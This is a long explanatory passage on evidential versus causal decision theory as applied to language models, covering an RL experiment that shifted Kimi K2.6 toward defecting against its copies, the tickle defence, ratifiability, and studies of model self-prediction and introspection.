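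Kimi wrote out its reasoning before it chose, and samples from different stages of training show how that reasoning changed. At the first step, Kimi noted that slashing is better whatever the copy does and at first decided to slash. It then argued that an identical copy would make the same choice, so holding would earn 1 point and slashing 0, and it switched to holding. In a sample from step 35, halfway through training, it still reasoned this way and held. By step 70, when training had converged, it chose to slash. It mentioned that the other trader was the same model but dismissed this as irrelevant, because the two choose at the same time and neither can influence the other.

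The change extended beyond the games. The researchers asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, and it chose CDT 3.4 times as often after training as before. On DTBench, 24 of its attitude answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, while 2 changed the other way. Random sampling alone should have produced about as many changes in each direction. Of those 24 questions, only 3 were about a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, while 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 involved a stag hunt (a game in which cooperating pays only if others do too), and 3 were abstract. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, so it had not simply forgotten what the theories recommend.

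Counting changed answers also misses smaller shifts. One attitude question gives results from the 2013 LessWrong survey and asks which theory the model agrees with more, given the results. Kimi chose CDT in 12% of about 1,000 samples before training and 25% after. Since it still usually chose EDT, this shift isn't one of the 24 changes.

Kimi's new opinion depended heavily on context. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, it answered yes in 0 of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 after. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it answered no every time, both before and after training. While reasoning about this second question, it usually came to agree with the forum that cooperation is rational. Someone with a settled view who knows what LessWrong recommends should give the same answer to both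 questions.

When Kimi rejected CDT, it seldom chose EDT instead. It mostly preferred FDT or a close relative, updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it observed anything. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as the correct theory 100 times out of 100. But in the informal test described earlier, Fable 5 took both boxes by default, which is the wrong choice under FDT. So the theory a model names does not reliably predict which boxes it will take.

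The experiment used one model and an artificial set of games, which the researchers designed to produce the effect as efficiently as possible. They think developers are very unlikely to train a commercial model on games like these. Ordinary training with several agents might exert similar pressure over a much larger amount of training, but that pressure could also be much weaker and less consistent. The researchers don't have a good estimate of how large the effect would be.

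They also consider how a developer might prevent it. Suppose a model always chose the policy it would want all its copies to follow. In the games that offered 2 points for slashing against a copy that held, it would always hold, so there would be no slashing answers to reinforce. But this protection depends on the payoffs. If slashing against a copy that holds earned 4 points instead of 2, and every copy held with probability q, each would expect

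q² × 1 + q(1 − q) × (−1) + (1 − q)q × 4 = 3q − 2q².

This is highest at q = 3/4, so the best shared policy would be to slash a quarter of the time. Training would then again have slashing answers to reinforce. The same calculation for the games that offered 10 points gives q = 9/16, so the protection would already fail there. Another suggestion is to instruct the model to use CDT during these games, so that it links CDT reasoning to the instruction and doesn't use it in other situations.

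### Why reinforcement learning favours taking both boxes

An earlier theoretical result helps to explain what happened in the Kimi experiment. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners in environments that respond to an agent's policy as well as its actions. For example, if other drivers learn that a self-driving car drives carefully, they will cut in front of it more often, even on a day when it happens to drive aggressively.

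In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p with which the agent takes one box, and it fills the opaque box with that same probability. The opaque box contains 10 when full, and the transparent box always contains 5. Taking one box is then worth 10p on average, and taking both is worth 10p + 5. Whatever the agent's policy, taking both earns 5 more. But the agent's average reward over both choices is

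p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when it always takes one box. An agent that always takes one box earns 10, and an agent that always takes both earns 5.

Bell and colleagues consider value-based learners, which estimate the reward of each action from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, every action it takes must be the best one given that policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time. A learner that started out taking one box would occasionally take both, estimate that this earns 5 more, and do it more often. The predictor would then fill the box less often, and the learner would end up earning 5.

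The same result applies to games against a copy. Bell and colleagues note that when the opponent follows the same policy as the agent, a policy is ratifiable exactly when both players following it is a Nash equilibrium. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only such policy is to defect.

The proof does not apply directly to Kimi, whose training adjusted the probabilities of its answers without estimating the value of each action. But in both cases the outcome arises because the learner compares actions while the policy that the others respond to stays fixed.

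The result requires the learner to keep trying every action. Otherwise, any policy that always takes the same action can persist, including always taking one box, for the same reason that an agent can go on taking the $5 note. Some learners never settle on any policy, and in some environments no learner of this kind can. The result also requires the predictor to respond to the agent's probabilities. If the predictor could instead foresee each individual choice, even a random one, with a fixed accuracy, rewards would be higher after taking one box, and the learner would come to take one box. Reinforcement learning therefore favours CDT when the random variation in the agent's choices carries no information about what the predictor or the copy has done, but not in general.

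Bell and colleagues' result makes the trend in commercial models more puzzling. Developers train these models with a great deal of reinforcement learning, yet more capable models have favored CDT less. Perhaps few of the training tasks resemble Newcomb's problem, or perhaps the opinions in the training text influence the models more than reinforcement learning does.

### An opinion about EDT is not evidential updating

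A model that argues for taking one box expresses an opinion about how agents should choose, but we can't infer from this how the model updates on its own output. If it writes an essay in favour of CDT, it still predicts each word from the words before it, including those it has just written. Its first sentence may commit it to the second, just as it would in an essay in favour of EDT.

The results described so far measure a model's self-commitment, meaning the influence of its earlier answers on its later ones, separately from the decision theory it endorses. Armstrong found that switching a model's answer to one question shifted its answer to another, but he didn't ask any model to choose between boxes. The Kimi experiment changed which theory a model endorsed, but didn't measure whether its self-commitment fell. Measuring self-commitment in Kimi before and after the training could connect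 the two results. If it stayed the same while the model's opinion changed, the opinion would have little effect on how the model conditions on its own text. Without such an experiment, neither result is evidence for the other.

Recommending a choice is also different from making one. In the surveys and most of DTBench, the boxes are imaginary and nothing happens to the model whichever it takes. In the training games, Kimi's answers determined how the training changed it. But even there, an answer of "hold" might simply have followed from whichever argument Kimi had just written.

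### Do models have the beliefs that either theory requires?

EDT and CDT both assume that an agent has probabilities for the possible outcomes and chooses according to them. An agent whose choices are unrelated to its probabilities follows neither theory, so it matters whether language models choose according to their probabilities in ordinary decisions, where EDT and CDT agree.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions from the forecasting website Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. They first obtained each model's probability that an event would happen, then showed the model the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that gives an event 60% when the market gives it 50% should bet that the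 event will happen.

At most 79% of a model's bets in any setting went in the direction that its stated probability implied, and the GPT models often bet against their own probabilities more than half the time. Most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so inability to do the calculation doesn't explain this. Changes in the models' beliefs after seeing the market's figure might explain some of the mismatch but not all of it, because a model that moved from 60% to 55% after seeing the market's 50% should bet less, but on the same side. The models were also fairly consistent in which side they bet on when the researchers changed the goal they had to maximise, so something stable other than their stated probabilities was guiding their bets.

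Pal and colleagues also tested how models update by giving a model some of a patient's measurements, asking for the probability that the patient had diabetes, and then asking again after revealing the remaining measurements. They used other probabilities from the same model to calculate what its second answer should have been under Bayes' rule. The typical difference between the actual and calculated answers ranged from about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the real diagnosis less well than the first, despite the additional measurements.

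The second question came in a later turn of the same conversation, presumably after the model's one-letter answer to the first. Given what Armstrong found, the first answer may have influenced the second. If so, the model's own output caused some of its apparent failure to follow Bayes' rule. Asking the second question in a new session, with all the measurements given at once, would show how much of the failure was due to the earlier answer.

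These models are now old, but newer ones still contradict themselves. As part of their index, Cooper and colleagues asked separate instances of a model for probabilities that should follow certain rules. For example, a model should never give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Even the best models they tested in August 2026 were well below perfect consistency on the 567 rules that the researchers had checked by hand. Models of the same generation answered DTBench's capability questions almost perfectly. Models can therefore be very good at saying what an agent with coherent beliefs should do without having coherent beliefs themselves.

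Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, test more strictly whether the probabilities a model states are the ones it acts on. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a disease and, in a separate session, for a decision about the same patient. Their test doesn't assume they know how the model values each outcome. If the stated probability guides the decision, then among patients given the same probability, the decision should be unrelated to the true diagnosis. If a model gives several patients a 30% chance of disease but more often chooses to treat those who turn out to be ill, it must have used information that it left out of its stated probability, so that probability can't be the belief behind its choices. The choice between any two actions should also shift in only one direction as the stated probability rises.

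In medical decisions like these, the choice is not evidence about the disease, so one probability per patient is enough. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent uses a different probability for each action, so an experimenter could ask a model, in separate sessions, how likely the million is if it takes one box and how likely it is if it takes both. If the answers were 80% and 20%, EDT would recommend taking one box when the transparent box contained less than $600,000 and both boxes when it contained more. The experimenter could then vary that amount and see where the model switched. A model following CDT would take both boxes at any amount above zero, and a model that had only learned that "one box" is the right answer might keep giving that answer well above $600,000.

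## What is the tickle defence, and when does it succeed?

An agent following EDT abstains in the smoking lesion problem because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Defenders of EDT reply that this is true only for people who don't know why they want to smoke, an argument called the tickle defence. If the lesion promotes smoking by making people want to smoke, a woman who notices her craving already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking gives her no more.

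Suppose that 800 people in a population of 1,600 have the lesion, which always leads to cancer. Of these, 720 crave cigarettes, as do 80 of the 800 people without the lesion. Seven in eight people with the craving smoke. One in eight people without it also smoke, perhaps to keep their friends company. Among people with the craving, those with the lesion are no more likely to smoke than those without it, and the same is true among people without the craving. As before, smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10.

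In the whole population, 640 of the 800 smokers and 160 of the 800 abstainers have the lesion. Among people with the craving, 630 of the 700 smokers and 90 of the 100 abstainers have the lesion.

| What she knows | P(lesion) if she smokes | P(lesion) if she abstains | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining | EDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall figures | 0.80 | 0.20 | −7 | −2 | Abstain |
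| That she has the craving | 0.90 | 0.90 | −8 | −9 | Smoke |

The craving screens off the act from the lesion:

P(lesion | smoke, desire) = P(lesion | desire).

Her prospects look worse once she notices the craving, but they are equally bad whether she smokes or not. Smoking is then better by exactly 1 under EDT, as it is under CDT.

### Knowing one's reasons without feeling an urge

Most choices don't come with a noticeable feeling such as a craving. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, imagines a player of Newcomb's problem whose little finger tickles whenever the million is in the box, but a real player could hardly expect such a signal. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that she doesn't need one, because knowing her own beliefs and desires is enough. Philosophers call a proposition that describes those beliefs and desires a *metatickle*.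 In *Rational Decision and Causality*, Eells claims that with this knowledge, EDT gives the same advice as CDT in all the supposed counterexamples to EDT.

His argument starts from the premise that a gene or a character trait can influence what a rational person does only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists among the key ideas of the defence that a rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation, and that she knows this.

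Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the remaining steps. Let C be the common cause of the act a and the state s, and let T be the metatickle. If C influences the act only through T, then

P(a | T, C) = P(a | T, not C).

Independence works in both directions, so for someone who knows T, the act is no evidence of C:

P(C | T, a) = P(C | T).

The act was evidence of the state only because it was evidence of C, so P(s | T, a) = P(s | T). In Newcomb's problem, C is whatever feature of the player the predictor relied on. A player who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the opaque box by choosing, so she takes both boxes.

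### Choosing what one would still choose afterwards

Richard Jeffrey, who had developed EDT in *The Logic of Decision*, reached a similar position without mentioning common causes. He held that an agent should judge her options by the beliefs she will have at the end of deliberation, when she knows what she has decided. This led him to the idea of *ratifiability*. Let a* be the decision to do a, and let V(b | a*) be the expected value of doing b for someone who is certain that she has decided on a. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, defines a as ratifiable if

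V(a | a*) ≥ V(b | a*) for every alternative b.

The definition separates a decision from the act that carries it out, so an agent can consider deciding one thing and doing another. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, a prisoner's decision is strong evidence of the copy's choice, but her act gives her no further evidence once she knows her decision. If she has decided to stay silent, she expects the copy to stay silent too. She would then serve one year for silence and none for confessing, so silence is not ratifiable. If she has decided to confess, she expects five years for confessing and eight for silence, so confessing is ratifiable.

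Jeffrey's rule changes EDT, whereas Eells claimed that EDT needs no change. The rule also assumes that once an agent has decided, her act gives her no further evidence. Bas van Fraassen suggested a case in which the act does give further evidence. Suppose that whatever might stop one prisoner from confessing after she had decided to would probably stop the other as well. If she has decided to confess but finds herself staying silent, she should expect the other to be silent too. She can therefore expect one year in prison if she stays silent and five if she confesses, so silence is ratifiable and confessing is not. Jeffrey had defended ratifiability in 1981, but by 1983 he accepted that it doesn't give the answer he wanted in every such case. Sobel finds van Fraassen's case far-fetched, since a stroke or a truth drug would hardly affect both prisoners at once, but agrees that a general rule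 should handle it.

### Deliberation as a source of evidence

Neither Eells's original argument nor Jeffrey's explains how an agent comes to know her final beliefs and desires. In the 1980s, Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a gradual process in which the agent treats her own inclinations as evidence. Huttegger presents this model and then changes one of its assumptions.

Let x be the player's probability that she will end up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Let r₁ be her probability that the million is there if she takes one box, and r₂ the same probability if she takes both. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × r₁, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × r₂ + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better whenever

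r₁ − r₂ < 0.001.

As she deliberates, x rises when taking both looks better and falls when taking one looks better. Skyrms also assumed that the gap between r₁ and r₂ shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either choice.

Suppose the gap is 3.92 × x × (1 − x). A player who starts undecided, with x = 0.5, has a gap of 0.98, so she leans towards taking one box. As x falls, the gap shrinks, until at x ≈ 0.00026 it equals 0.001 and the two options look equally good. If x fell any further, taking both boxes would look better and x would rise again. She therefore stays there, almost certain to take one box but never fully decided, even though the tickle defence was supposed to lead her to take both.

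Huttegger argues that she has no reason to stop deliberating at that point. The options look equally good, but her choice is still correlated with the contents of the box, so she may have more to learn about herself. In his model, r₁ and r₂ keep moving towards each other as she deliberates, whatever the value of x, and stay equal once they meet. If the gap starts at 0.98 and halves at every stage, it falls below 0.001 after ten stages. She then stops leaning towards taking one box and starts leaning towards taking both, and x rises to 1.

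The gap only has to fall below 0.001, so the player doesn't need perfect self-knowledge. But the model assumes that deliberation removes the correlation and doesn't explain why it should. Huttegger accepts that it sometimes won't, for example if the player believes that the predictor knows more than she does about how she decides. He shows that if she can keep learning about herself, her deliberation won't get stuck partway, as it does in Skyrms's model.

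### When independence is not enough

In the smoking and Newcomb problems, one act is better in every state. Once act and state are independent, EDT recommends that act whatever probability the agent gives to each state. When no act is better in every state, EDT's recommendation can depend on those probabilities, and deliberation may settle on the wrong ones.

In Khan's example, Death in Damascus, Tereza meets Death, who tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death is very good at predicting where she will be. Surviving is worth 10, dying is worth 0, and fleeing subtracts 1 from either value.

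| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Tereza stays | 0 | 10 |
| Tereza flees | 9 | −1 |

Without deliberation, an evidential agent stays, because she expects to die in either city and staying spares her the journey. A causal agent can't settle on either choice. As soon as she is inclined to stay, she expects Death in Damascus and prefers to flee, and the reverse happens when she is inclined to flee. In some versions of CDT, her probability of fleeing ends up slightly below 1/2.

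Let r₁ be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if Tereza stays, and r₂ the probability that he is there if she flees. Staying is worth 10r₁ and fleeing is worth 9 − 10r₂, so fleeing is better when r₁ + r₂ < 0.9. The choice therefore depends on the sum of the two probabilities, whereas in Newcomb's problem it depended on their difference, which deliberation reduces. Khan considers it plausible that the probabilities move towards each other at the same speed, in which case their sum never changes. If they start at r₁ = 0.01 and r₂ = 0.99, both end at 0.5, staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4, and Tereza is certain to stay. If the sum had started below 0.9, she would have been certain to flee. She can reach the causal agent's mixed answer only if the probabilities change at just the right speeds, and Khan thinks agreement that depends on this looks forced.

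The result also casts doubt on the model of deliberation. Tereza ends up certain that she will stay, yet she thinks there is only an even chance that a reliable predictor foresaw this. If certainty about staying made her expect Death to be in Damascus, she would again want to flee, and she would probably be as unsettled as the causal agent.

Sobel had made a similar objection in 1986. In his example, he is at a cinema and wants popcorn, but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that whenever there is popcorn, the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen too briefly for him to notice, and that he will go to the counter only if this signal influences him. Going is therefore strong evidence of popcorn, and EDT tells him to go. As he becomes convinced that he will go, he becomes convinced that there is popcorn. Even if going then stops being evidence of popcorn, he now gives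 popcorn a probability of nearly 1 whether he goes or not. So he goes, although he started with good reason to think the popcorn had sold out.

A defender of EDT could answer that the agent knows his own calculation, not a signal, persuaded him to go, so his inclination was never evidence of popcorn. But the agent has to recognise this before he starts treating his inclination as evidence, because learning later that his going is independent of whether there is popcorn doesn't restore his original belief.

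### How much self-knowledge does it take?

David Lewis granted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge would never face a Newcomb problem. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who can't quite tell how strong their desires are.

The requirement can be demanding. In the smoking example, a woman has to be about 98% sure that she has the craving before EDT tells her to smoke. Suppose she is only 95% sure. Abstaining would then be some evidence that she doesn't have the craving, and would lower that probability to about 73%. Her probability of having the lesion would be about 0.89 if she smoked and 0.68 if she abstained. Smoking is worth −7.9 and abstaining −6.8, so EDT tells her to abstain.

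Huttegger replies that every theory of rational choice makes idealising assumptions. CDT, for instance, requires beliefs about all the relevant causes, which real people may not have either. To follow any theory, an agent needs access to the beliefs and desires that go into the calculation. He also cites Robert Stalnaker's point that people can know their beliefs without being able to put them into words. This reply is fair if the aim is to compare the two theories at their best, but it doesn't help the woman who is 95% sure. CDT would advise her to smoke however little she knew about herself.

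The common cause might also affect the choice by some route other than motives. Suppose the lesion weakens self-control as well as causing the craving, so that among people with the craving, 95% of those with the lesion smoke, compared with half of those without it. Then 94% of smokers with the craving have the lesion (684 of 724), compared with 47% of abstainers with the craving (36 of 76). Even for a woman who knows all about her craving, abstaining would still be evidence that she lacks the lesion, and EDT would again recommend abstaining.

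Eells considered whether the common cause could change how an agent decides, as well as what she wants. He assumed that she believes any effect on how she decides is insignificant compared with the training and genes that made her rational. Huttegger describes an agent for whom this assumption fails. She lacks *integrity*, meaning that her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts don't fully determine what she does. She has to regard herself partly as an outside observer would. Huttegger concludes that EDT and CDT disagree only when an agent expects not to be fully in control of her choice. That makes the disagreement less common, but people with habits and addictions are often in that position.

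### Certainty about one's own act

Too much self-knowledge causes a different problem. Suppose the woman knows her motives and knows that she always chooses the act with the highest expected value. She can then work out that she will smoke, so she gives abstaining a probability of zero. As in the five-and-ten problem, she would have to divide by zero to calculate the expected value of abstaining, so she can't compare it with smoking.

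Some philosophers think an agent can't assign probabilities to her own acts while she is still deciding. Huttegger assumes she can, and handles a probability of zero by considering what happens as the probability approaches zero. Jeffrey likewise spoke of an agent who is nearly certain to do what she has decided.

This makes the calculation possible, but the result depends on why the agent might fail to do what she expects. If the woman would abstain only because she had dropped her lighter, abstaining is no evidence about whether she has the lesion. If she would abstain only because her self-control was unusually good, and the lesion weakens self-control, then abstaining is still evidence that she doesn't have the lesion, however unlikely she is to abstain. The same problem arises in the case of van Fraassen's prisoners.

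### Two boxes after all

Many people favour EDT because it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Terry Horgan, Paul Horwich, Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden among the philosophers who defend that choice. If the tickle defence works in that problem, an evidential agent takes both boxes and usually finds the opaque one empty. For these philosophers, using the defence to protect EDT from the smoking lesion problem would remove the theory's main advantage.

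Eells and Jeffrey wanted EDT to recommend taking both boxes, so they didn't see this as a drawback. They were trying to get the causal theorist's answers without building causation into the theory.

An evidentialist who wants to smoke and take one box has to explain how the two problems differ. She could point out that the lesion influences a desire, while the predictor forecasts the choice. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time even among players who know their motives and have the same ones. Those who take one box still usually find the million, so knowing her motives doesn't screen off her choice from the box's contents. If the predictor had based its forecast only on each player's desires, her choice would give her no further evidence about the box once she knew her own desires. Whether the tickle defence applies therefore depends on how the predictor works, which the usual statement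 of Newcomb's problem doesn't specify.

An evidential agent who would take one box without examining her motives may prefer not to examine them. If examining them would lead her to take both boxes, she has the same reason to avoid it as she has to refuse a free look inside the opaque box.

### Paying for good news

In *Exploiting EDT* (2014), Benya Fallenstein doubted that the smoking lesion was a good argument against EDT for artificial agents, since an AI system would know its own goals and could take them into account. Fallenstein therefore described a case where this knowledge doesn't help.

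An evidential agent invests in the stock market and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent's behaviour finds out whether there is a scandal and works out whether the agent would pay $100 million if asked. The researcher then e-mails the agent, explaining the whole scheme and asking for the money, in only two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse.

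Suppose the e-mail arrives. If the agent pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. Under EDT, the agent pays, although the payment has no effect on whether there is a scandal. An agent known to pay receives the e-mail whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. An agent known to refuse has an expected loss of only 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million.

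The scandal did not cause the agent's desires, so the agent learns nothing about the scandal from knowing them. The agent's choice is connected to the scandal only because the researcher considers both when deciding whether to send the e-mail.

Abram Demski, in a comment on the post, tries to apply the tickle defence anyway. If the agent already knows that it is the kind of agent that pays, it knows that the researcher predicted this. The e-mail then means that there is no scandal whether or not the agent pays, so it should refuse. But refusing contradicts the assumption that it is the kind of agent that pays. Demski thinks the agent is more likely to suppose, when it considers refusing, that the researcher foresaw the refusal. It would then expect a scandal if it refused, so it pays.

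*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) discusses a similar blackmail case and concludes that neither perfect self-knowledge nor ratifiability helps when the correlation between act and outcome is perfect. Whether ratifiability helps depends on what the researcher predicts. If the prediction always matches the act, even when the agent doesn't act as it decided, paying is ratifiable. If the prediction matches only the decision, an agent that has decided to pay can infer that there is no scandal and would do better to keep its money, so paying is not ratifiable.

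### The conditions for success

If an agent's act and a state of the world have a common cause, the act gives her no further evidence about the state when:

- the common cause influences the act only through her motives, meaning her beliefs and desires;
- she knows those motives before she acts;
- whatever else makes her act vary, such as chance, habit or a slip, is independent of the state once her motives are known.

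EDT then agrees with CDT whenever one act is better in every state. In problems like Death in Damascus, where the best act depends on the state, the agent also needs the right probabilities for the states.

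## Does the tickle defence explain what language models do?

In the two-box game, a model that learned from informed experts becomes too confident about a box it opened at random. In his comment on *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents*, Caspar Oesterheld likens such cases to one of the easiest versions of the smoking lesion problem. He thinks that the tickle defence handles them easily and that an agent that applies EDT properly gets them right, so there is nothing to fix.

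Oesterheld describes how an agent ought to reason, which leaves open whether language models reason that way. Researchers designed most of the relevant experiments for other purposes, so the claims about language models below are inferences, not published results.

### A guess with and without a tip

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. An expert gets a tip that is right 90% of the time and opens the box it names. A model trained on records of these games, which leave out the tip, learns that an opened box contains the prize with probability 0.9.

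If the model then plays with a tip in its context, the tip screens off its choice from the prize's location, just as the smoker's craving screens off the decision to smoke from the disease. When the tip names box 1, the probability that the prize is there is 0.9 both before and after the model chooses, whichever box it opens.

Without a tip, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2 and the sampler draws one. The draw has no connection to the prize, so the probability that the drawn box holds the prize is still 0.5, but the model learned a conditional probability of 0.9. A self-aware agent would stay at 0.5 because it would know that it had no tip. Similarly, the man in Oesterheld's example, who stays at home to gain evidence of his health, knows that he never checked how he felt.

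So the defence says what an agent should believe if it knows why it acted. It describes a language model only if the model represents how its output arose and uses that information. A model might do so partially. Let s be the probability it gives to having followed a tip. Its belief that the opened box contains the prize should then be

0.9 × s + 0.5 × (1 − s) = 0.5 + 0.4s.

A model that knows it guessed has s = 0, and a model with the full delusion has s = 1. A measured belief of 0.7 would mean that the model treats its guess as if there were an even chance it came from a tip.

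This error need not affect which box a model opens, since both look equally good, but it matters if the model can decline to play. Suppose the prize is worth $100 and opening a box costs $70. A program that compares expected values using the learned probability calculates an expected gain of $20, so it plays and loses $20 on average. With the correct probability, EDT and CDT both recommend declining.

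### What the sampler's draw is evidence of

The defence can fail for people because a common cause may affect their actions through habit or weak self-control as well as through their motives. A language model has fewer such routes. Its weights and its context determine the probability of each token, and the sampler adds a random number that has nothing to do with the prize. For someone who knows the weights and the context,

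P(X | context, token) = P(X | context)

for any fact X that the token doesn't itself influence. In this respect a language model suits the tickle defence better than a smoker does.

The draw isn't even reliable evidence of what the model preferred. If a model gives a true answer a probability of 0.8 and a false one 0.2, it will produce the false answer in about one run out of five, although it favoured the true answer in every run. Shkolnikov uses the term "selection misattribution" for treating such an output as the model's preference. He adds that when a user asks the model to explain its choice, the model may make up a rationale after the choice has entered the context. This can happen without random sampling, because the request for an explanation also changes the context.

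Whether the tickle defence describes a language model therefore depends mainly on the model's self-knowledge. The probabilities that the network computed just before sampling aren't enough, because they would be the same if an expert were about to make an informed move instead. The model's predictions must also reflect the fact that its own sampler made the choice.

### Two samples from one model

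When a model plays against a copy of itself, its choice can be evidence about the copy's choice because both have the same tendencies. In the trading game from Kimi K2.6's training, holding the price earns 1 point if the copy also holds and −1 if the copy slashes, while slashing earns 2 points if the copy holds and 0 if the copy also slashes.

Let p be the probability that the model holds, given this prompt. Both instances have the same p, but each samples its action separately. If the model knows that p is 0.7, the copy will hold with probability 0.7 whatever the model does, so knowing p has the same effect as noticing the craving. Holding then has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 and slashing has 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so EDT recommends slashing, as CDT does.

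Now suppose the model is uncertain about p, with mean m and variance Var(p). Its own choice is then evidence about p:

P(copy holds | hold) = m + Var(p) / m

P(copy holds | slash) = m − Var(p) / (1 − m).

The difference between these probabilities measures the strength of the evidence:

r = Var(p) / (m(1 − m)).

Holding is worth 2 × P(copy holds | hold) − 1, and slashing is worth 2 × P(copy holds | slash). EDT therefore recommends holding only if r, the first probability minus the second, is greater than 1/2.

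| What the model believes about p | r | Value of holding | Value of slashing | EDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Slash |
| All values from 0 to 1 are equally likely | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Slash |
| It is either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.36 | Hold |
| It is either 0 or 1, with equal probability | 1 | 1 | 0 | Hold |

To cooperate, an evidential agent must therefore be very unsure how it will behave, even if it has the same weights as the other player. Before training, Kimi argued that an identical copy would make the same choice, which amounts to assuming that p is 0 or 1. In the prompts that offered 10 points for slashing against a copy that held, a model with m = 1/2 would need r to exceed 5/6.

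A little self-knowledge can remove a model's reason to cooperate. Suppose a model thinks p is either 0.1 or 0.9, then learns that it held in one earlier run of the same prompt. It is now 90% confident that p is 0.9, and r falls from 0.64 to 0.39. EDT now recommends slashing, even though the model has just learned that its copy will probably hold.

Reasoning written before the choice can have a similar effect. In the maze experiment, Okcu and colleagues found that the model typically settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning, after changing its preferred move six times on average. It explicitly named a direction as its answer 29 times before that point and 1,751 times after it. So a model's written choice usually reveals little beyond what its earlier computation had already settled.

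If Kimi has written a long argument for holding in the trading game, writing "slash" next would be a slip in this run and almost no evidence of what the copy will write, since the copy has its own sampler and its own reasoning. An evidential agent that evaluated only the last word would therefore slash. It would have an evidential reason to hold only if it treated the reasoning and the answer as one choice. Similarly, once the prisoner has decided to stay silent, she does better by confessing.

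If both instances used the same random numbers, they would write identical text, so each choice would be evidence about the other even to an agent that knew p. An evidential agent would then hold and get 1 point instead of 0. At a temperature of zero, where the program always takes the most probable token, p can only be 0 or 1.

### Can a model predict its own choices?

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They asked questions such as whether the model's answer to a prompt would be an even number, and trained each model on thousands of correct predictions about itself. They also trained other models on the same kind of examples to predict the first model's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of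 the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, so the advantage didn't come from one model being more capable.

The copy problem requires a probability, and the results on this are better than the raw accuracy suggests. Binder and colleagues trained the models only on their most likely answers, but the models also learned roughly how likely those answers were. In a task about animal names, the average error in Llama's predicted probabilities fell from 23 percentage points to about 9. If a model's uncertainty about p had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around a mean of 1/2, r would be only 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04. Self-knowledge that accurate would be more than enough for EDT to recommend slashing.

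However, the models succeeded only in predicting very short answers. They did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Training them to predict themselves also did not clearly improve their coordination with copies. A model that reasons at length before choosing in a dilemma produces the kind of long output that these models could not predict.

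Binder and colleagues tested models that are now old, and later results are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's own explanations help predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models do, even stronger ones. It also finds this advantage in Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, so access to a private chain of reasoning can't fully explain it. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

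Lindsey discusses another explanation: models are good at predicting similar models, and a model is most similar to itself. This would make no difference to the copy problem, because an accurate estimate of p screens off the model's choice regardless of where the estimate came from.

It does make a difference when a model has to detect that it guessed. One test uses temperature, which controls how often the sampler picks less probable tokens. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) has a model write a sentence and judge the temperature used to write it. The same model and other models then make that judgement from the prompt and the sentence alone. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) says that models' reports follow the style of the text instead of the temperature setting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models predict their own temperature no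 better than that of other models. The sampler applies the temperature after the network has finished its computation, so a model could learn the setting only indirectly, such as by comparing the tokens drawn with the probabilities it had computed.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call a report introspective only if it depends on internal states that the input doesn't reveal and the model represents something about its own processing. One of their examples is "my answer was produced by guessing", which is what a model in the two-box game needs to represent.

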